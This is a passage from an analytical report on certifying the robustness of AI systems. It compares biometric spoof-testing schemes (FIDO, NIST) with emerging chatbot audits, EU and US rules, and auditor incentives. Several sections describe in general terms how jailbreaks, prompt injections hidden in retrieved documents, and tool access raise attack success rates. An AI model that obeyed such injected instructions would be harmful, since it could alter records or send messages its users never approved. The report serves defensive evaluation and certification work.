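The best-known flaw in this step is Frozen Heart. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute it to incomplete descriptions in the original papers on the proof systems, which led programmers to implement the systems incorrectly. Including every public value and commitment in the hash fixes the flaw. Fixed software can produce sound proofs, but proofs made by the old version remain suspect, so a relying party needs to know which version made the proof.

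A harder problem is that security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform itself treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Cryptographers have long known of artificial protocols that are secure with an ideal hash but insecure with every real one. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) reports that Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov extended this finding in 2025 to a class of natural protocols. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls the situations where their attack works still highly contrived, but says the result rules out general security proofs for the transform.

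This attack seems a smaller risk for a robustness certificate than a missing check, because it needs a specially designed computation and the auditor can insist on a standard circuit for computing the bound. An auditor who is still worried can choose the random challenges personally, but a hospital or regulator who wasn't involved would then have to trust the auditor's account of the exchange.

### The system around the model

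Users rarely interact with a bare model. Suppose the hospital uses a program that expands abbreviations before passing text to its classifier. "MI" and "MS" are one edit apart, but the program turns them into "myocardial infarction" and "multiple sclerosis", which are many edits apart. A bound for one edit to the classifier's input therefore doesn't cover one edit to what a doctor types. The auditor has to certify the program and the classifier together.

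A chatbot has many parts, and changing one can change how often attacks succeed. Suppose that in a test, the model gives harmful answers to 20% of attack prompts and its filter misses 5% of those answers. The system's attack success rate is then 1%. If the developer switches to a model that gives harmful answers to 60% of the prompts, and the filter still misses 5%, the rate rises to 3%. The filter could also miss more than 5% if the new model words its harmful answers differently.

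Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can have the same effect. A hospital might fine-tune the chatbot on its own medical conversations to make the answers more useful, without intending to weaken its refusals. But the training also changes the weights that produce the refusals, so the old test results are not reliable evidence about the new weights.

Tools can increase the harm an attack does. A successful jailbreak of a chatbot that only writes text produces a harmful answer, but if the chatbot can also send email or change patient records, the same weakness can cause harm before anybody reads the answer. Tools may also bring in text from strangers, which can contain prompt injections.

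Retrieved documents are harder to handle because they may change every day, while the weights and filters stay the same. A chatbot that looks up treatment guidelines could read a new document with hidden instructions the day after the audit. Hashing the document collection would detect the change, but a certificate that became void with every new guideline would be useless. The auditor can instead plant hostile documents during the test and certify the chatbot for a defined source, such as a library that only hospital staff can edit.

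### Which changes should void a certificate?

The simplest rule is that any change to the system voids the certificate. It is easy to enforce with a commitment, but it could discourage developers from repairing a jailbreak, since each repair would cost them the certificate. A better rule depends on whether the change could make the certified claim false. For a chatbot whose certificate gives an attack success rate, it could work like this:

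| Change | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | Void |
| Filter removed, replaced or made more lenient | Void |
| Extra filter that can only block answers | Stands, but the auditor rechecks harmless requests |
| New standing instructions or a higher temperature | Void, unless the audit covered them |
| New tool, or more permissions for an old one | Void until the auditor tests the chatbot with it |
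| New document in a source that the audit covered | Stands |
| New type of source, such as the open web | Void |
| New hardware or number format | Suspended until the auditor repeats a sample of the tests |

The extra filter is an exception. It can turn a harmful answer into a refusal but not the reverse, so it can't raise the attack success rate on a fixed set of single prompts. This is less certain in a long conversation, where a blocked answer can lead the attacker to try something else.

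The last row would be too lenient for the hospital classifier. A few different words in a chatbot's answers shouldn't change its attack success rate much, but a mathematical bound may not hold in a different number format, so the developer would have to recompute it.

Some developers update their chatbots too often for a full expert test each time. The auditor could rerun its stored attacks automatically after each update and issue a provisional certificate valid for a few weeks. This would catch updates that reopen old weaknesses, but not updates that create new ones.

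A commitment to the model's files won't reveal every change in the table. Tools and document sources often run on other companies' servers, and the hospital may add them itself after buying the chatbot. The certificate therefore has to bind the hospital as well as the developer. If the hospital connects the chatbot to its email system, the chatbot needs a new test even though the developer has changed nothing.

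## Who certifies robustness today, and under what rules?

Accredited laboratories already certify face and fingerprint recognition against deliberate attack. They try to fool these machine-learning systems with spoofs, such as a photo held up to the camera or a fake finger made of gelatin. Certificates for chatbots and other general AI systems are newer and much looser, and the law mostly lets developers check robustness themselves.

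### How a spoofing test works

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to test spoof detection and which error rates to report. Certification programmes set the pass limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, publishes the best-documented limits in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). It certifies biometric parts of login devices, such as fingerprint sensors, and systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

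FIDO groups spoofs by the effort they take. Anyone can make a Level A spoof within a day, for example by showing a social media photo on a phone. A Level B spoof, such as a paper mask or a gelatin finger, takes up to a week and some skill. The certification test leaves out Level C, which covers spoofs by experts with silicone masks and similar equipment.

1. The vendor gives the laboratory the product, along with software for running and logging the tests. It chooses the product's sensitivity setting, which then stays fixed.
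2. The laboratory picks six Level A and eight Level B spoof types, and FIDO approves them. Four of the Level B types have to target the product's particular technology.
3. Fifteen people enrol in the system. The laboratory makes one spoof of each type for each person, 210 in total, and checks their quality, for example on a system without spoof detection.
4. A tester tries each spoof ten times, which gives 150 tries per type. Each try can include several attempts, up to the product's normal limit, and the spoof succeeds if the product accepts it on any of them.

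As the testing company iBeta (2022) explains, FIDO tests the full system, so a spoof has to get past the spoof detector and also match the enrolled person.

| Certificate | Limit on successful spoofs | Most that may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Login component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each type | 22 of 150 |
| Login component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each type | 10 of 150 |
| Selfie check, both levels | 7% for each type and 4% overall | 10 of 150 and 84 of 2,100 |

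A product has to meet the limit for every spoof type, so it can't make up for a weakness against gelatin fingers by rejecting every paper printout. Certificates for chatbots could copy this rule, because an average attack success rate over many techniques can hide one that nearly always works.

The limits apply to the rate observed in the test, not to an upper bound on the true rate. If 10 of 150 tries succeed, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is about 11%. Even that is too low, because the 150 tries involve only 15 people and aren't independent. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. A product with a true rate of exactly 7% would fail on a given spoof type about half the time.

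FIDO also measures how often a product accepts a stranger who presents their own face or finger. It warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, just as random typos reveal little about deliberately chosen ones. In version 4.1 of the requirements, the table and the text give different limits on this rate, 0.01% and 1%, for two of the four login levels.

### What the vendor, the laboratory and the public learn

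The laboratory attacks the finished product, but its report must also describe the product's settings and spoof defences. The vendor therefore can't keep its defences secret from the laboratory or FIDO. For software-only products, the vendor delivers a sealed package that runs under the laboratory's sole control, and the vendor may not receive or keep the test images. This gives the laboratory some of what an enclave would provide, but relies on a contract instead of hardware.

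The attacks aren't secret, because the laboratory has to send the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials well before testing. A vendor could tune its product to those 14 recipes, so a pass is weak evidence that the product would catch a spoof made another way. The vendor doesn't know which faces or fingers the laboratory will copy, but this matters less if the product recognises the material the spoof is made from.

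The public learns very little from certification. A FIDO certificate includes the product's name and version, the level achieved, the matching spoof limit, the test environment and the dates (FIDO Alliance, 2024). Certificates for selfie checks expire after three years. The laboratory may give its full report only to the vendor and FIDO, though the vendor may pass it on. A bank that relies on a Level 2 login component can therefore learn from the certificate that no tested spoof type succeeded more than 7% of the time, but not which type succeeded most often. Some certifications are confidential and don't appear in the public list.

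FIDO's rules for changes to a certified product are a useful example. A hardware change that affects performance requires a new certification. After a major software change on the same sensor, the laboratory can retest the product with data it collected earlier, but only if the vendor has never received that data. A minor software change needs only a written justification. The rule on stored data protects against the same problem as single-use tests for AI models, at a lower cost.

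### NIST's hidden attacks

The US standards agency NIST tested 82 spoof detectors from 45 developers while keeping its attacks secret, as described in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). The developers sent their software to NIST, which ran it on its own computers with about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine ones. Each developer could submit at most two detectors, so nobody could learn much about the secret images through repeated submissions.

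All nine types of attack were publicly documented, but NIST didn't reveal which ones it was using. After the test, it named only the types that several developers could already detect well. The others are still secret, so NIST can use them again without developers knowing what to tune against. But the secrecy also prevents a bank from finding out which attacks its detector misses.

The table shows the best result for each type when a detector may wrongly reject 1% of genuine images. In an impersonation attack, somebody pretends to be another person, while in an evasion attack they try not to be recognised.

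| Attack type | Impersonation attacks missed | Evasion attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Accuracy varied widely, and only a small share of the detectors did well. Against some attack types, every detector had a high error rate. All the detectors' error rates rose, some sharply, when the image was zoomed in so that the edge of the photo and the attacker's hands were out of view. Many may therefore have been detecting the edge or the hands instead of the fake face.

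Even these figures overstate the industry's performance, because each one comes from whichever detector did best on that type, and no single product achieved all of them. The perfect score on silicone masks also comes from only 207 images. With no misses in 207 independent tries, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 1.4%. Correcting for picking the best of 82 detectors raises it to about 3.5%.

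Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate detectors, and the combination beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack.

NIST didn't certify anything, and its test covered only software that judges an existing picture or video, which excluded cameras with special sensors and systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head. But the test protected both sides' secrets without cryptography, because developers were willing to trust a government agency with their software. AI companies may be less willing to hand over their weights.

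### Why spoofing is easier to certify

An examiner can write a list of spoof types that covers most cheap attacks. Phone makers sell the same fingerprint sensor for years, so the tested product is still the one in use. Testers can easily tell whether an attack worked, because the product either accepts the spoof or doesn't. With a chatbot, an attacker can invent a new kind of jailbreak in an afternoon, the developer may change the system every week, and somebody has to judge whether each answer gave the attacker real help.

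The list of spoofs keeps growing. ISO/IEC (2024) raised the recommended minimum number of spoof types in its standard for mobile devices from three to six. A bigger gap is in testing for injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software. FIDO currently requires the vendor to document its protections against these attacks, and the laboratory only checks the documents. FIDO says later versions may include penetration tests.

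Other bodies have started to address injection attacks. A European specification, CEN TS 18099, covers them and, according to a news item on the FIDO Alliance's website, will be the starting point for an international standard. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the certification body Kantara had added injection attacks to its criteria. A face verification system could therefore hold a valid certificate from 2025 that involved no practical test against this well-known type of attack.

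### Certificates for AI systems in general

A certificate can mention AI security without measuring robustness. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers a company's AI management system, which is its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. An accredited body checks that the company has such a system and follows it. Two certified chatbot developers could both test for jailbreaks on a schedule, record the results and discuss them at management meetings, yet one's chatbot could give harmful answers to 1% of attack prompts and the other's to 60%.

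A draft rule from HITRUST, an information security certifier well known in US healthcare, is more specific but has a similar limitation. It requires developers to evaluate, at least twice a year, whether they need measures such as adversarial training or randomized smoothing. They must document the evaluation and implement any measures they find necessary. The developer of the hospital classifier could comply by documenting a decision that it needs neither. The hospital would then know that the developer had considered the problem, but not how many typos it takes to change a code.

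AIUC-1 goes further because it includes testing with attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the scheme in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas. According to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, the security requirements include third-party adversarial robustness testing. The Cloud Security Alliance says the scheme assesses safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

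AIUC does the technical testing by attacking the system, while a separate firm such as BSI, the British standards company, audits the developer's policies and controls. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This schedule suits chatbots much better than FIDO's three-year certificate, though a quarter is still a long time for a system that changes weekly.

One concern that Zeltser, a security executive, raises in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which system to certify and which tools and data to include. A hospital could buy a chatbot that can change patient records and find that the certificate covers a version that only answers questions. He advises buyers to check which model versions and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the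 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

For robustness, a buyer should also ask for the attack success rate, the number of attempts, and whether the developer knew the attacks, because a certificate that records only that adversarial testing took place could accompany almost any test result.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and deals with adversarial inputs under cybersecurity. Developers have to take measures against these inputs "where appropriate". The article sets no numerical pass mark, such as a perturbation distance or an attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings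 in these provisions.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside check required. Outside bodies help assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The hospital classifier might be exempt altogether if it only prepares bills and isn't part of a medical device.

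These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models came first. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator or achieve a particular result.

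Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while few organisations can do the work. Even when neither exception applies, the evaluation is for the developer and the regulator, and it doesn't give a hospital a certificate it could rely on.

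### Voluntary promises in the United States

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and not legally binding. The external auditor might not test any jailbreaks if its job is only to check that the internal controls exist.

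Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could learn far more about the safeguards than an outsider sending prompts, and would be better able to notice if the developer swapped models. But an evaluator working on the developer's computers would probably reveal its attacks to the developer. The companies could protect the attacks by combining the pledge with an enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot. As of early October 2026, the accord and the pledges were commitments to outside scrutiny, not certification schemes with a standard to pass.

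### Where a robustness certificate fits

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

| Level | Status in January 2026 |
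|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with more private information and less reliance on their statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, and would rule out significant deception by the company |

A certificate based on attack tests of a chatbot would fall under AAL-1. It covers one system, and the auditor usually has to trust the developer about which version is being tested. Running the test in an enclave would remove much of the need for that trust, but it wouldn't raise the audit to AAL-3, because the auditor would still know nothing about the rest of the company.

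A zero-knowledge proof of a robustness bound doesn't fit on the AAL scale. If its rounding is sound, the developer can't lie about the bound, which is the kind of confidence AAL-4 aims for. But the proof covers only one mathematical claim about one classifier, and the developer could be careless about everything else, including who can change the text before it reaches the classifier. A certificate should therefore state an assurance level for the company and describe the evidence for the robustness claim separately.

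The paper also recommends that an audit's findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, much as certain changes to a system should void its robustness certificate.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, for the insurer AIUC, or for AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. They have an interest in audits becoming more common. This doesn't make the levels wrong, and the admission that the top two aren't feasible counts in the paper's favour. But developers and buyers should also have a say in setting the levels.

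### Who pays the auditor?

In both FIDO's programme and AIUC-1, the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high.

FIDO limits the damage a lenient laboratory can do by dividing up the work. The laboratory runs the tests, but FIDO accredits it, approves its test plan, compares spoof types across laboratories and decides whether to issue the certificate. The laboratory's work is therefore checked by a reviewer that the vendor didn't choose. FIDO isn't fully independent of the industry, though. It charges vendors for certification ($12,000 for members and $15,600 for others, according to a 2024 FIDO Alliance page), and the editors of its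 requirements include people from Amazon and from iProov, a face verification vendor.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that selling insurance keeps it honest, because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage. This argument is good when the harm leads to an insurance claim, such as when an agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account. It is much weaker when a jailbreak helps somebody build a weapon, because the victims may never be able to trace the harm to the chatbot or claim on the policy.

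*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people who move between an auditor and a developer wait before starting the new job. It also recommends standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper calls for a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of US public companies, and for research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

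The simplest change to robustness certification would be to stop developers from choosing their tester. All developers could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign an accredited tester to each audit. This would remove testers' incentive to be lenient, but developers would have to give access to a tester they hadn't picked, so protecting their secrets would be even more important.

### Access and liability

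The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, leaves decisions about access largely to developers, who "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. It distinguishes confirming how a developer did its own tests from applying independent methods. The Forum calls the second kind a robustness assessment. This checks whether the developer's conclusions hold up and may not involve attacking the model, so a buyer who sees the term in a report can't infer that anyone tried a jailbreak.

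Flexibility is sensible because different risks need different tests, but if access is optional, a developer that expects a bad result can offer less of it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, treats outside access as both a way to strengthen assessments and a security risk that developers and evaluators have to manage. This seems a better starting point for a certificate than optional access, because it focuses on how to grant the necessary access safely. A certifier could publish the minimum access it needs for each claim and refuse to issue a certificate without it.

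Liability affects what auditors are willing to do and certify. Searching for jailbreaks may violate a developer's terms of use, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for good-faith testing that follows established practice. The proposed protection is narrow so that injured people still have somebody to sue.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The defence would encourage developers to get certified, but it is risky because it would also make a certificate from a lenient body very valuable. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency, which would make lenient ones easier to identify.

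Auditors could bear some of the liability instead. If a hospital could sue an auditor for a careless certificate, the auditor would have a reason to test thoroughly and to state exactly what it had tested. It would also charge more, and it might refuse to certify chatbots because outside experts jailbreak them so reliably. A workable rule would hold the auditor responsible for following the stated test and reporting it accurately, but not for attacks invented later.
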